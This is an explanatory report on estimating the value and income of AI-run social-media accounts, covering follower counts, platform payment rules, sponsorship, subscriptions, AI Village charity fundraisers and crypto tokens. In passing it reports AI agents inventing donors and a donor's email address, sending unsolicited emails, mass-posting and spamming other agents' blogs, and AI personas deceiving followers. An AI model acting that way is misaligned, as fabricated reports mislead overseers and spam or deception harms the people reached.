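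Opus was active for 1,530 hours over the year, across all its goals. Even if it had spent every hour on the newsletter, that would be about 44 minutes per subscriber. Each dollar of its hourly running cost would then add at most 73 cents to the cost of a subscriber. The calculation leaves out the organisers' time and that of another agent, GLM-5.2, which helped with many of the articles. It also leaves out the publicity that came with belonging to the Village, which had grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. An unknown agent with the same writing ability might have found far fewer readers.

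Individual posts drew few reactions. Reletter's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page from a newsletter directory, shows two counts under each of five recent posts, presumably likes and comments. They range from 4 to 44, and the highest equals about 2 per cent of 2,100 subscribers. Many people read a newsletter without reacting to it, so these counts don't measure how many read the posts, and it is worth asking the operator what share of subscribers open the emails.

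Other openly artificial accounts had similar difficulties. In *Two Weeks on the Timeline*, an agent's account of its own experience, Donna (2026) reports 219 followers after seventeen days and an X account that was already dead. AI Digest records that Twitter suspended the Village's Gemini agent in 2025 after it accidentally posted its own password. For another goal, the agents emailed more than 50 charities and other non-profits and received no replies. These cases involved older models, and newer ones may handle logins and forms better, but in 2026 only Opus could log in to Substack for its joint work with GLM-5.2.

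In their TikTok study, Stanusch and colleagues found no relevant correlation between a video's reach and whether it carried an AI label, which gives little support to the idea that people avoid accounts that admit to being AIs. How the platforms distribute posts may explain more. TikTok shows videos to people who never asked for them, whereas people have to find a newsletter and give it their email address. Newsletter subscribers are therefore harder to gain, but the newsletter can email them again without depending on a video feed.

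AI agents, like human operators, may choose to post in high volume. When the Village agents were given the goal of running YouTube channels in May 2026, they began with a burst of uploads. An organiser stopped it, calling it "the opposite of what this week's goal was about", according to AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026). Some of the agents then began reviewing one another's videos. An assessor who sees hundreds of posts should therefore check whether anyone watched them.

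### Discounting a follower count

A public follower count can include purchased followers, inactive users, and bots, each of which requires a different check.

Bought followers tend to arrive in batches that no popular post explains, and they may vanish together when a platform removes them. The follower losses on TikTok fit this pattern, although they don't prove that anyone bought followers. Stanusch and colleagues also mention signs of artificially inflated growth and view counts on some YouTube channels that used AI-made material in every video. An assessor who doubts a follower count therefore can't simply use views instead. The assessor should ask for daily follower figures and compare each jump with the posts and reposts of the preceding days.

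Inactive followers are harder to identify from outside, because many real people read without ever posting. An account's reach gives a rough check. Of the 129 TikTok accounts with more than 10,000 followers, 40 didn't get 100,000 views in 30 days. For an account with 10,000 followers, 100,000 views would be ten per follower, counting views from non-followers. Some of these accounts may have posted little. The operator's statistics are better evidence if they show how many followers saw a typical post.

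An audience can also consist entirely of other AI agents. *AI-Gram* (Shin, 2026) describes a picture-sharing network of 1,007 agents. Each agent looks at its feed and recent interactions, chooses an action such as posting, commenting or following, and waits 10 to 45 minutes before repeating the cycle. Humans may like posts but can't post, comment or follow, so every account has zero human followers, regardless of the follower count on its profile.

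The agents didn't follow one another much either. The 20 busiest accounts had each published between 61 and 130 pictures and had between 1 and 25 followers. Together they had 1,655 posts and 118 follows, or about 14 posts per follow. AI-Gram has no ranking algorithm to promote popular posts, so heavy posting there couldn't lead to the sudden spread that TikTok's feed can produce.

A high ratio of interactions to followers is not evidence that the followers are human. Shin found that AI-Gram posts with chains of picture replies averaged 13.0 interactions, compared with 1.7 for other posts, though the 13.0 includes the replies themselves. Software may have produced nearly all of those 13 interactions, but on an ordinary platform the same number for an account with six followers would suggest an unusually devoted audience.

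The same problem exists on platforms built for people. Willison's *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky* describes bots that answered posts with courteous objections to draw the people who wrote them into an argument. *The VCR Prophecy*, written by an AI agent, reports that the agent's followers on a platform also used by humans include other agents. An assessor shouldn't automatically value such followers at zero. They may repost to people or have permission to buy things, and Bourdieu's point that a network's worth depends on what its members hold applies to them too. The assessor should list agents separately and give them value only where there is evidence of what they can do.

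These categories overlap, since a bought follower is often also inactive. The safest method is to draw a random sample from the full follower list and put each follower in the first category that fits. The invented example below samples 400 of an account's 50,000 followers.

| First category that fits | Number in the sample | Estimate for the whole account |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | 60 | 7,500 |
| Automated, but not bought | 40 | 5,000 |
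| Inactive person | 120 | 15,000 |
| Active person | 180 | 22,500 |

Suppose 50 of the 60 bought followers were also inactive. Subtracting the bought, automated and inactive followers separately would remove those 50 twice and give 16,250 active people instead of 22,500. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 22,500 runs from about 20,100 to 24,900, and mistakes in sorting the followers would widen that range.

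If the operator had spent $5,000 on the account in money and labour, the cost per follower would be 10 cents based on the public count. The cost per active person would be about 22 cents, with a margin of error from 20 to 25 cents.

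## Estimating income from advertising, sponsors, subscribers and account sales

Platforms, sponsors, subscribers and buyers of whole accounts set different conditions for paying, so an account that earns well from one may earn nothing from another.

### TikTok's conditions for payment

TikTok's main scheme for paying creators is the Creator Rewards Program. According to TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024), to join, a creator must be at least 18, have at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the last 30 days, and hold a personal account in good standing in a place where the programme runs. Only original videos longer than a minute earn money. The amount depends on a video's originality, how long people watch it, how much they interact with it and how well it matches popular searches. Accounts whose viewers watch more advertising get extra. The announcement gives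 no percentage split of advertising revenue, so an outsider can't work out a creator's pay from advertising prices.

Because of the age condition, an AI agent can't enrol itself. An adult has to hold the account, even if that adult never writes a post.

Stanusch and colleagues checked how many of the 354 TikTok accounts they monitored could meet the main conditions.

| Condition (each row also requires those above it) | Accounts | Share of all 354 |
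|---|---|---|
| Monitored during the study | 354 | 100% |
| More than 10,000 followers | 129 | 36% |
| At least 100,000 views in 30 days | 89 | 25% |
| At least one video longer than a minute | 62 | 18% |

Counting followers alone would have put the number of accounts able to earn at 129, more than twice the true maximum of 62. Even that maximum is generous, because a single long video was enough to put an account in the last row, each video also needs 1,000 views of its own, and the researchers could not see which accounts had enrolled or received money.

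The study found that just 13 per cent of the videos were eligible. Its results section applies this figure to all the accounts' videos, but its summary seems to apply it only to videos from the 129 accounts with enough followers. If the summary is right, the share across all the accounts is lower.

Length was the main obstacle. Most of the videos lasted five to eight seconds, because video models produce clips of about that length, and a one-minute story needs at least six of them. Some accounts had padded their videos by joining two versions of the same story, which TikTok might well not count as original. In one, children fall into a hole and a cat rescues them, and then the same thing happens again with slightly different pictures.

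The 62 accounts may all be ineligible by now. Storrito's *How TikTok's AI Rules Affect Creator Rewards Program Eligibility*, a blog post from a company that sells software for Instagram, reports that TikTok now excludes entirely AI-generated videos, though creators may still use AI for captions, colour correction and some background footage. The 2024 announcement doesn't include this exclusion, and a vendor's blog is weak evidence of a platform's rules. An assessor can check a particular account by asking to see its programme dashboard, which shows whether its videos are eligible.

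### What TikTok pays per view

Backstage's *6 Ways to Cash in With TikTok's Creator Rewards Program* cites an estimate by Influencer Marketing Hub that creators typically earn $0.40 to $1.00 or more per 1,000 views. TikTok pays only for "qualified" views, which come from different users who watch for more than five seconds in the recommendation feed. Paid and artificial views don't count. The view count on a public profile is therefore larger, possibly much larger, than the number of views that earn money.

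Individual creators report very different incomes. In Passionfruit's *How Much Did A Creator With 55,000 Followers Make In A Week*, a creator posted three eligible videos and earned $26.27. Fortune (2023) interviewed people who said they made between $3,000 and $6,000 a month from the programme's predecessor, including one who was about to quit his job because it had gone so well. These were human creators describing their own earnings, and the press accounts may overstate typical income because reporters don't often seek out low earners.

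The older figures may also be out of date. IBTimes UK's *TikTok Creators' Rewards Programme Faces Drastic Pay Reductions* describes complaints in 2026 that payments had fallen sharply. These complaints don't establish an average either, but they are a good reason not to base a current estimate on 2023 rates.

### YouTube, Facebook and X

In 2025 YouTube gave creators 55 per cent of advertising revenue from ordinary videos and 45 per cent of the creators' pool for Shorts, its short vertical videos. To qualify, a channel needed 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or ten million Shorts views in 90 days. YouTube pays through Google's AdSense, which can require proof of the payee's identity and address.

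In July 2025 YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule the "inauthentic content" rule and clarified that it covers mass-produced videos. YouTube called the change minor and said that such videos had never been eligible for payment. Tubefilter (2026) reports that new guidance in July 2026 also left the rules unchanged, but divided the excluded material into three categories: generic or repetitive content, unsatisfying or off-putting content, and AI personas that deal with sensitive topics.

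None of this bans AI-made videos. McClure (2026) reports in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* that YouTube is neutral about the tools a creator uses and that the limits apply to payment. A channel can earn money from videos in which an AI-generated character has a new adventure each episode, but not from videos in which the character always meets the same fate or an AI "doctor" gives medical advice.

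An assessor can roughly repeat YouTube's review of a channel. YouTube's staff can't watch every video, so they may concentrate on the channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and the videos that account for most of its viewing time. If someone watches ten of the most popular videos and ten of the newest and can't tell the videos apart afterwards, the channel's advertising income is at risk.

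That risk extends to money the channel has already earned. YouTube can delay payments for up to 90 days while it investigates. If it links earnings to a violation, it can deduct them from the channel's unpaid balance or future income. Size offers little protection. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, an average of about 294 million each. Human creators who never show their faces said that the crackdown had penalised them too, so losing payments doesn't prove that an AI ran the channel.

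The largest estimate of income from AI-made videos comes from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports that Kapwing examined the 100 most popular channels in each country, 15,000 in total, and found 278 that posted only AI-generated videos. These channels had 221 million subscribers, and Kapwing estimated their combined income at about $117 million a year. That is roughly $421,000 per channel, or 53 cents per subscriber.

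Those figures are estimates of what the channels might have earned, not records of payments. They cover channels that had already reached the top 100 in their country, which are far more successful than typical AI-made channels. Kapwing did the survey in late 2025, before the new guidance.

Facebook's main scheme, Content Monetization, is open only to creators whom Meta invites. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists further conditions, including that an account be at least 30 days old and have a manager aged 18 or over. Another Meta scheme comes close to putting a price on followers. Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026) offers three months of payments to established creators who are new to Facebook or returning to it. A creator whose following on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube has reached 100,000 gets $1,000 a month, and one who has passed a million on any of those platforms gets $3,000.

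Someone with 100,000 followers elsewhere could therefore receive $3,000 in total, or three cents per follower. Someone with just over a million could receive $9,000, or about 0.9 cents per follower. In return, they must post at least 15 Reels, Facebook's short videos, in each 30-day period, according to The Next Web's *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month*. The videos can include AI-generated material as long as it is original to the creator. At the production costs in Stanusch and colleagues' study, 15 short AI-made videos would cost between $12 and $38.

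An operator who accepts that offer still has to satisfy Meta's other rules. *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (Meta, 2026) defines original content as material the creator filmed or produced directly, and warns that accounts posting mainly unoriginal content may lose recommendations and payments. *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* (Bell, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Meta announced it would reduce the reach of creators who don't disclose their use of AI.

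Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that Meta will stop recommending creators to new people if they repeatedly post unlabelled AI-generated content. Creators can make a post eligible for recommendation again by labelling it or winning an appeal, and obvious cartoons don't need a label. She doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well, but it could affect many accounts. In Stanusch and colleagues' TikTok study, 55 per cent of AI-made posts had no label.

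To qualify for payments from X in 2025, creators needed a paid subscription, 500 verified followers and five million impressions in three months. X pays creators according to how its paying subscribers engage with their posts, so free accounts and most bots add little to a creator's income from X, even if they make up most of the follower count.

### Sponsors

Sponsorship has no universal follower threshold. If the sponsor and the operator deal directly, the platform usually gets no share of the fee. Platforms can still set standards. TikTok, for example, reviews commercial videos that creators submit through its marketplace and classes a video as low quality if it fails a basic test of image, sound or content.

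In the AI Forensics study, Stanusch and colleagues found that only 12 of the 383 accounts they first identified posted advertisements or sponsored content. Accounts more often promoted products for making similar accounts, with 38 using their profiles to advertise AI tools, websites or courses on making viral videos.

Two of the 12 accounts promoted health supplements. One first posted AI-generated images of women, then health advice, and then advertisements for real products, still with AI-generated pictures. The other switched from AI-generated health videos to conventional advertisements. Engagement fell steeply on both after the advertising began, though the account that kept its AI-generated style seemed to do somewhat better. One of the two had disappeared from TikTok by November 2025.

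The researchers suggest that TikTok may have limited the posts' reach or that viewers weren't interested in supplements. Two accounts are too few to tell which, especially as the subject, the style and the presence of a sponsor changed at around the same time. The drop matters to anyone pricing a sponsorship. If an account averages 50,000 views, a sponsor that pays $500 for a post expects to pay $10 per thousand views. If the post gets only 10,000 views, the sponsor has paid $50 per thousand and is unlikely to come back.

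A controlled test would separate these explanations. For eight weeks, the operator could keep the subject and style the same and randomly choose which posts carry a sponsor's message, using a discount code to track sales. To test whether people react differently to an artificial presenter, the sponsor could give an AI persona and a human the same script and show each version to a random half of an audience. This comparison would be worth making before assuming that an AI persona can charge as much as a human with the same number of followers.

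Stanusch and colleagues found that the accounts disclosed some paid partnerships but not others. In the United States, endorsers must disclose that a company has paid them. The Federal Trade Commission's 2023 guides include endorsers that only appear to be people, and a 2024 rule bans testimonials from customers who don't exist. A "paid partnership" label therefore won't fix the legal problem with an AI persona's claim that a supplement cured her insomnia. An assessor should leave income from such posts out of any forecast, since a regulator, the platform or the sponsor could end it at any time.

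### Subscriptions and merchandise

An account that no advertising scheme would accept can still make money by selling directly to followers. The best-documented recent case is "Emily Hart", an AI-generated conservative American woman whom the journalist Ej Dickson wrote about for WIRED in April 2026. KQED, a public broadcaster, interviewed both Dickson and the operator, a 22-year-old medical student in India who goes by "Sam". Because Sam ran the business himself, his income isn't evidence of what an agent could earn alone.

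Most of the details are Sam's own claims. According to IBTimes UK's *Indian Student Behind Top MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Admits She's AI*, he said Google's Gemini chatbot had steered him towards conservative Americans because older men in that group had more money to spend and were more loyal to creators. Google disputed this, saying Gemini had only answered a question about how to reach a particular political audience. Creative Bloq's *Could the Emily Hart AI hoax change the internet forever?* quotes Sam as saying every Reel he posted got three million or five million views.

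Some followers then paid for sexualised AI-generated images on Fanvue, a subscription site, and others bought political clothing. Sam estimated, according to Moneywise, that the images and clothing together brought in a few thousand dollars a month. The Daily Dot reproduces a post by Dickson saying he had made "just a few grand", without giving a period. The two reports agree if she meant a monthly figure, but not if she meant the total. For example, $3,000 a month for a year is $36,000, twelve times a total of $3,000.

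Either figure looks small relative to the number of views. If Sam posted ten Reels in a month, each with three million views, and made $3,000, he would have earned ten cents per thousand views. That is well below the usual estimates for TikTok's scheme, even though his customers were paying him directly. The income didn't last long either. Instagram banned the account for fraudulent activity in February 2026, about a year after its launch, though the Facebook version was still up in April. Sam also said that a left-leaning persona didn't attract the same interest, but a single attempt by one operator is poor evidence about either group.

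"Jessica Foster", an AI-generated US Army soldier and Trump supporter, had a larger known audience, gaining a million Instagram followers within a few months (Diaz, 2026, *Post-truth and beyond*). The account's anonymous operator used it to lead men to a page selling foot-fetish content on OnlyFans, another subscription site.

An account with a million Instagram followers could earn very different amounts from subscriptions. If a subscription costs $10 a month and the site keeps 20 per cent, OnlyFans' long-standing share, the operator receives $8 per subscriber. That comes to $800 a month if one follower in 10,000 subscribes and $8,000 if one in 1,000 does. Both rates are hypothetical, and the Instagram profile would not show which was closer, so the assessor needs the number of paying subscribers.

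OnlyFans also checks creators' identity documents, so an account fronted by an AI-generated soldier must have a real person's documents on file. An operator can therefore be anonymous to a million followers but still have given a name to the company that pays.

Merchandise doesn't need such a large audience if the profit on each sale is high. Stanusch and colleagues found two accounts that promoted only their own products. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, summarise an investigation into a real German doctor who flooded social media with AI-generated health content under a pseudonym and used it to sell books. An assessor valuing such a business should count the profit on each book after printing, refunds and shop fees, because sales figures alone will overstate its value.

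### Claims of $13,450 and $43,000 a month

Claims that AI-made accounts earn $13,450 or $43,000 a month have spread widely on social media. No independent accountant has confirmed either figure. Both may be true, but a figure in a post or screenshot doesn't show whether the month was the best or an average one, what the operator spent, or how many accounts failed before one succeeded.

Some people who make such claims profit from them, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Stanusch and colleagues describe Yapper.so, a website that sells tools for making viral AI videos and displays reviews from customers who say their income has grown. The names on three of the reviews appear to match AI-made social-media accounts, and two of those accounts link to Yapper in their profiles.

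One way to check an income claim is to calculate how many views it would require. At $0.40 to $1.00 per 1,000 qualified views, earning $13,450 a month requires between 13.5 million and 33.6 million views, and earning $43,000 requires between 43 million and 107.5 million. Only two of the 354 accounts in the TikTok study had at least 43 million views of any kind during the month, so an operator who attributes $43,000 a month to TikTok's scheme is claiming an unusually large audience.

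Subscriptions could produce the same income from far fewer people. At $8 each after the site's share, $13,450 takes about 1,680 subscribers and $43,000 takes 5,375. The claim is therefore possible for an account with a devoted following, but the operator should be able to produce a subscriber list of about that length.

To confirm a claim, an assessor should watch the operator log in and export twelve months of payment statements, then match them to bank deposits and subtract refunds and reversed card payments. The operator should also list every account they have run, including those that failed or that a platform removed, and what they spent on tools, advertising and labour. The assessor should also check who made the payments. A fee from a company whose software the account promotes is real income, but it isn't evidence that the software works as advertised.

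### From followers to a year's income

The invented account in the opening ledger had 150,000 followers at the end of its year and 5.1 million views in the final quarter. If views continue at that rate, it will get 20.4 million over the next year. The ledger doesn't specify a platform, so the low and middle cases treat the account as a TikTok account and the high case treats it as a YouTube channel.

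| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | $0.40 per 1,000 eligible views | $0.70 per 1,000 eligible views, plus $3,000 from Creator Fast Track | 53 cents per subscriber |
| Source of the rate | Backstage | Midpoint of the range in Backstage; Meta | Kapwing, as reported by Dömös |
| Share of views eligible | 13%, from Stanusch and colleagues | 13%, from Stanusch and colleagues | Already reflected in the rate |
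| Income for the year | $1,061 | $4,856 | About $79,000 |
| Income less $2,640 upkeep | −$1,579 | $2,216 | About $77,000 |

The low and middle cases assume that the eligible 13 per cent of videos attract 13 per cent of the views and that TikTok counts all those views as qualified. If TikTok excludes fully AI-generated videos, income from TikTok falls to zero in both cases. The $3,000 from Meta is available only once, so the middle case loses $784 in the following year. None of the cases includes the operator's labour.

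Passionfruit's figure provides a rough check. A weekly income of $26.27 from 55,000 followers is about 2.5 cents per follower per year. At that rate, this account would earn $3,726 a year, which is between the low and middle cases, though the estimate assumes that one human creator's income for one week is typical of the whole year.

The high case is about 75 times the low one. Most of that gap exists because the high case uses the average of 278 very successful channels, so an assessor shouldn't treat the midpoint of $40,000 as the likely income. The high case suits only a channel that YouTube already pays and that has similar viewing figures to those 278. For an account with no payment history, the low and middle cases are better starting points.

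Discounting these results again for bought or inactive followers would also be a mistake. The low and middle cases start from views, which inactive followers don't produce, and Kapwing's rate divides income by all subscribers, active or not. The assessor can add sponsorship and subscription income where the operator has records of it. One $4,000 fee like the one in the ledger would nearly double the middle case, so the assessor needs to know whether that sponsor plans to return.

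### What a buyer might pay

Sale prices for social-media accounts are hard to document because platforms' terms often prohibit the sales. A listing on an unofficial marketplace shows only the seller's asking price. Better evidence would be a signed contract, a matching payment and proof that the buyer still controlled the account several months later. When a whole business is sold, the price may also cover a brand, a website and a mailing list, so the assessor shouldn't attribute all of it to the followers.

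Without a reliable sale price, an assessor can start from the account's expected future earnings, which are again its monthly profit *m* divided by its monthly chance of loss *p*. A buyer interested only in income should also allow for the chance *r* that the platform closes the account because of the sale:

maximum price = (1 − *r*) × *m* ÷ *p*.

Suppose *r* is 20 per cent and *p* is 10 per cent. In the high case, the account makes about $6,400 a month after upkeep, so it would be worth up to roughly $51,000. In the low case, it loses money every month, and a buyer who wants income should pay nothing for its 150,000 followers.

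Even the $51,000 depends on the income continuing after the sale. YouTube can extend a ban on earning to a person's other channels, so a buyer who is already banned may not be able to earn from the new one. The buyer of an AI-run account may also lose followers if the sale includes the password but not the agent, because those followers may like the particular voice that the agent's instructions and model produce.

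## Estimating income from donations

An account can also ask its followers for money and offer nothing in return. The best public evidence of how well AI agents do this comes from the AI Village, where AI Digest ran the same charity fundraiser in April 2025 and April 2026. The newer models raised about a quarter as much as the older ones.

### The 2025 campaign

The first campaign began on 2 April 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1. By 24 April the organisers had kept only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and replaced the others with newer models. The agents chose to raise money for Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements to children, and added the Malaria Consortium for donors in the EU who couldn't give through the first charity's page.

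AI Digest credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with most of the work that reached the public. The model set up the first donation page, ran the Twitter account, answered questions from the public, sent a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want their donations to do as much good as possible. Its most popular tweets were written as imaginary mosquito company executives panicking about malaria prevention. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot before o1 had earned enough standing to post a fundraising appeal.

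Anyone watching could write to the agents in their group chat. Viewers explained which buttons to press and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it had made up a donor's email address. They also distracted the agents with requests for games and Spanish maths exercises.

The campaign closed on 9 May, having raised $1,984 of its $7,000 goal. According to *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, the agents' final appeal, 17 supporters had given $1,481 to Helen Keller International and nine had given $503 to the Malaria Consortium.

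Much of this money seems to have come in over a few days. The agents raised about $300 in the first week. The total was $400 in mid-April, according to the working notes in AI Digest's *o1*, a profile of that agent, and $1,678 on 23 April, according to those in AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. If both sets of notes were up to date, nearly two-thirds of the final total arrived over about eight days.

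Agents' notes are weak evidence, though. The subtotals listed under that $1,678 add up to $1,704. When an organiser asked o1 about major donors, it described three philanthropists and a family foundation, none of which existed. An assessor should take donation figures from the fundraising platform instead.

### The 2026 campaign

The second campaign began exactly a year later, with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two more models joined for the last few days. An organiser suggested choosing a widely known charity, and the agents picked Doctors Without Borders (MSF).

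AI agents raising money for charity built a 29-page website, two games and two YouTube videos, according to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), which includes a summary by a language model. They also posted on X, on a site for programmers and on several networks for AI agents. In *New YouTube Video* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), one of the agents offered free code reviews in exchange for donations, so any resulting gift would be closer to a sale.

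The organisers had closed the group chat to viewers in August 2025, but the agents still got some help from people. A supporter called Minuteandone reported broken links, suggested making a game, and told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel.

AI Digest reports a final total of $510 from 17 donors. AI Village (2026), the campaign's page on the donation site Every.org, still showed $505 in November 2026. The other $5 probably came through a separate page run by MSF, whose donations the agents included in their totals.

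| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26 | 17 |
| Average per donor | $76 | $30 |
| Time the Village was running | 60–66 hours | 68–93 hours |
| Raised per agent-hour (four agents) | $7.52–$8.27 | $1.37–$1.88 |
| Twitter followers | 177 on 23 April | About 10 |

The 26 donors in 2025 may include people who gave to both charities. The hours are also uncertain. AI Digest lists 93 "agent hours" for 2026, which appears to be the Village's running time, not the total across agents. It may also include weekends, when the Village was closed. AI Digest's timeline lists 46 hours for an October 2025 goal, but AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) lists 38. The eight-hour difference equals two weekend days at four hours each. The 2026 campaign covered 17 weekdays, or 68 hours at four hours a day.

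Neither campaign looks profitable. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* puts the cost of computing and infrastructure at around $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents. If four of 15 agents worked on the 2026 campaign for 23 days, and each agent accounted for an equal share of that cost, the campaign cost about $2,000, or four times what it raised.

### Why the newer agents raised less

AI Digest's main explanation is that people were less excited to follow the second campaign. It says most donations in 2025 came from people watching the agents' progress. In 2026 those people could no longer join in the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser was less novel because many of them now used agents at work.

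The donor figures fit this explanation only partly. The number of donors fell by 35 per cent, but the average gift fell by 61 per cent. If the 17 donors in 2026 had given as much on average as those in 2025, the total would have been about $1,300. People who are less excited may give less, but one or two large gifts could also have raised the 2025 average a lot.

The 2025 agents also faced account restrictions, which makes those restrictions a weaker explanation. o1 was suspended from Reddit, and AI Digest reports that both of the team's Twitter accounts were suspended or inaccessible on the last day.

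The 2026 agents faced a new rule against contacting people without approval. It grew out of an incident on Christmas Day 2025, when a Village agent sent the programmer Rob Pike an unsolicited thank-you email. Pike was furious, and the organisers told the agents to stop sending such emails, as Willison (2025) describes in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. During the fundraiser, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) reported in *$320 Raised for MSF!* that several requests to post on sites such as Reddit were still awaiting approval. A bug also wiped out one day's requests. Nobody knows how much the blocked messages would have raised, and charities had not answered the agents' earlier emails.

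The agents did a lot of promotion but aimed most of it at other AIs. On ClawPrint, an agent blogging platform with 37 writers, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Promoting to other AIs still had some use in reaching people with money. One message on the Every.org page comes from a person and their Claude agent, who had got to know the Village's agents during an earlier goal.

The agents also had the wrong target for almost two weeks because they believed that the 2025 campaign had raised $232. On 10 April, gemini-3-1-pro celebrated beating that total with $235 (*FINAL COUNTDOWN*, 2026). An organiser corrected them four days later. The mistake may have made them try less hard, although their donation page asked for $5,000 throughout.

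The choice of charity may also have mattered. GiveWell, which many effective altruists rely on, had recommended both of the 2025 charities. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) appealed for MSF on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter warned that the agents' comments might be spam and that the agents hadn't explained what MSF had to do with effective altruism.

These explanations can't be separated by comparing two campaigns, because the models, the chat, the outreach rule, the charity and the public's familiarity with agents all changed between them. Any one of these changes could explain the whole gap, and better models could have raised the total while something else lowered it by more. The totals are also small enough for chance to matter, since one more $500 gift would have nearly doubled the 2026 result.

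A better test would run several teams of the same agents at the same time, for the same charity. The organisers would randomly decide which teams have an open chat and which may contact people freely. Even then, the teams would compete with each other for attention, and none could be the first AI-run fundraiser.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether newer models are better at persuading people to give. In a separate experiment, AI systems were better than professional canvassers at raising donations, so the Village agents may have had more trouble finding donors than persuading them.

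### Followers and spectators

An assessor needs to know why donors gave, because their reasons affect whether an account can raise money again. It probably can if the money came from its followers. It may not be able to if people gave because the account was part of a famous experiment, and a buyer or copycat operator would benefit little from that fame.

In 2026 GPT-5.4 had ten or so Twitter followers, so at least seven of the 17 donors can't have been among them. The notes from 23 April 2025 list 177 followers and about 20 donors. If all those donors had been Twitter followers, more than one follower in ten would have given money, which is possible but would be a remarkably high rate.

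Donors' names and messages suggest that they were spectators. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes list four gifts to the Malaria Consortium, two of them from "ImaginativeLocust" and "HorribleSwan", which look like the handles of viewers in the Village chat, such as "PracticalSlug". On the 2026 page, five of the six donors shown left a message. All five praised or encouraged the agents or their project, and only two also mentioned the merits of the cause.

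These clues don't fully show which channel led to a donation, since a person can find the experiment through a tweet, follow the account and then watch the agents for a week before giving. An operator who wants to know has to plan for it before the appeal, most simply by using a different donation link for each channel and asking donors where they first heard of the campaign. The two donation pages in 2025 didn't do this, because the agents divided them by where donors lived.

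Links may also become less informative if donors start giving through AI assistants. *Nonprofits can now raise more with Agentic Giving from Fundraise Up* (Funk, 2026) describes a product that lets people donate inside a chat with an AI assistant without visiting a website. A donor who sees an appeal on X and then gives this way might leave no record connecting the donation to the appeal. Funk works for the company that sells the product, so the article is not good evidence of how many people will use it.

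Random timing avoids this problem. Suppose an account has 20 days to raise money and posts an appeal on ten of them, chosen at random. It receives a total of $600 on the days with an appeal and $400 on the others. The appeals brought in an estimated $200, and the account would probably have received about $800 of the $1,000 without them. If followers tend to give a day or two late, the operator should leave a gap after each appeal. With only a handful of donors, one large gift could still distort the estimate.

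### From a campaign to a forecast

Dividing donations by followers gives absurd results when the donors aren't followers. By 23 April 2025, the Village had raised about $9.50 per Twitter follower. In 2026 it raised about $51 per follower because it had so few followers. Applying those rates to the invented account with 150,000 followers would give forecasts of $1.4 million and $7.7 million, and the higher one is based on the less successful campaign.

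A better starting point is the number of people who have already done something the account asked. The invented account got 1,500 petition signatures. If 2 per cent of those people gave $30 each, the 2026 average, an appeal would raise $900. The 2 per cent is a guess, and signing a petition is free. A small trial appeal would therefore give a better estimate than any rate borrowed from another account.

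The assessor must then determine who would keep the $900. Money that goes to a charity isn't income for the account and can't pay for the agent's computing, but it does show that the account can influence where other people's money goes.

### Who can receive the money

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't own donations or open a bank account. Payment and fundraising services require a person or organisation to receive the money, and the payments leave a record that an assessor can check.

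An account called "claude.opus.46.model" owns the 2026 donation page, but the recipient is MSF, listed with its US tax number. *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), written by one of the agents, states that they never handled the funds. The 2025 page for the second charity, Agent Village's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, also gives a registered charity number, but it carries a notice that the charity had not consented to the appeal or reviewed what the user wrote. A charity's name on a page therefore doesn't show that the charity knows who is running the account.

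An assessor can look up the number in the official register and ask the charity whether the money arrived. Finding the operator takes another step, because MSF's registration does not identify who ran the campaign. The Village's operator is easy to find because the agents openly name AI Digest. *Sage Future*, the donation page, lists AI Digest as a project of Sage, a US non-profit, and GoFundMe's *Sage Future, Inc* gives the same tax number and a Delaware address. If an account is anonymous, the assessor may need the fundraising platform to disclose who opened the page.

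If the money goes to the operator instead of a charity, the payment service's records may identify the operator. But the name could belong to a friend or a shell company, so the assessor should also find out who can withdraw the money. Cryptocurrency can bypass these services, as it did with the investor Marc Andreessen's grant to Truth Terminal, because anyone can create a wallet without giving a name. The first identity check may then come only when someone exchanges the cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

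## Estimating income from crypto tokens

A crypto token is an entry in a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronized. Whoever has a wallet's secret key can send its tokens to someone else. Anyone can create a new kind of token in a few minutes, such as a memecoin, which is based on a joke. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) attributes a memecoin's value largely to hype among small investors, which depends on the internet lore around the joke. An account that supplies this lore can therefore attract gifts of tokens from people who hope it will mention those tokens.

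A token's market capitalisation is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens that exist. If there are a billion tokens and the last one sold for a cent, the market capitalisation is $10 million, though buyers may have paid in far less than that. Many memecoins trade through a liquidity pool, a fund that holds both the token and a more established currency. Software swaps one for the other at a price that depends on how much of each the pool holds. Sellers trade with the pool instead of having to find a buyer, so they can only be paid from the currency in it.

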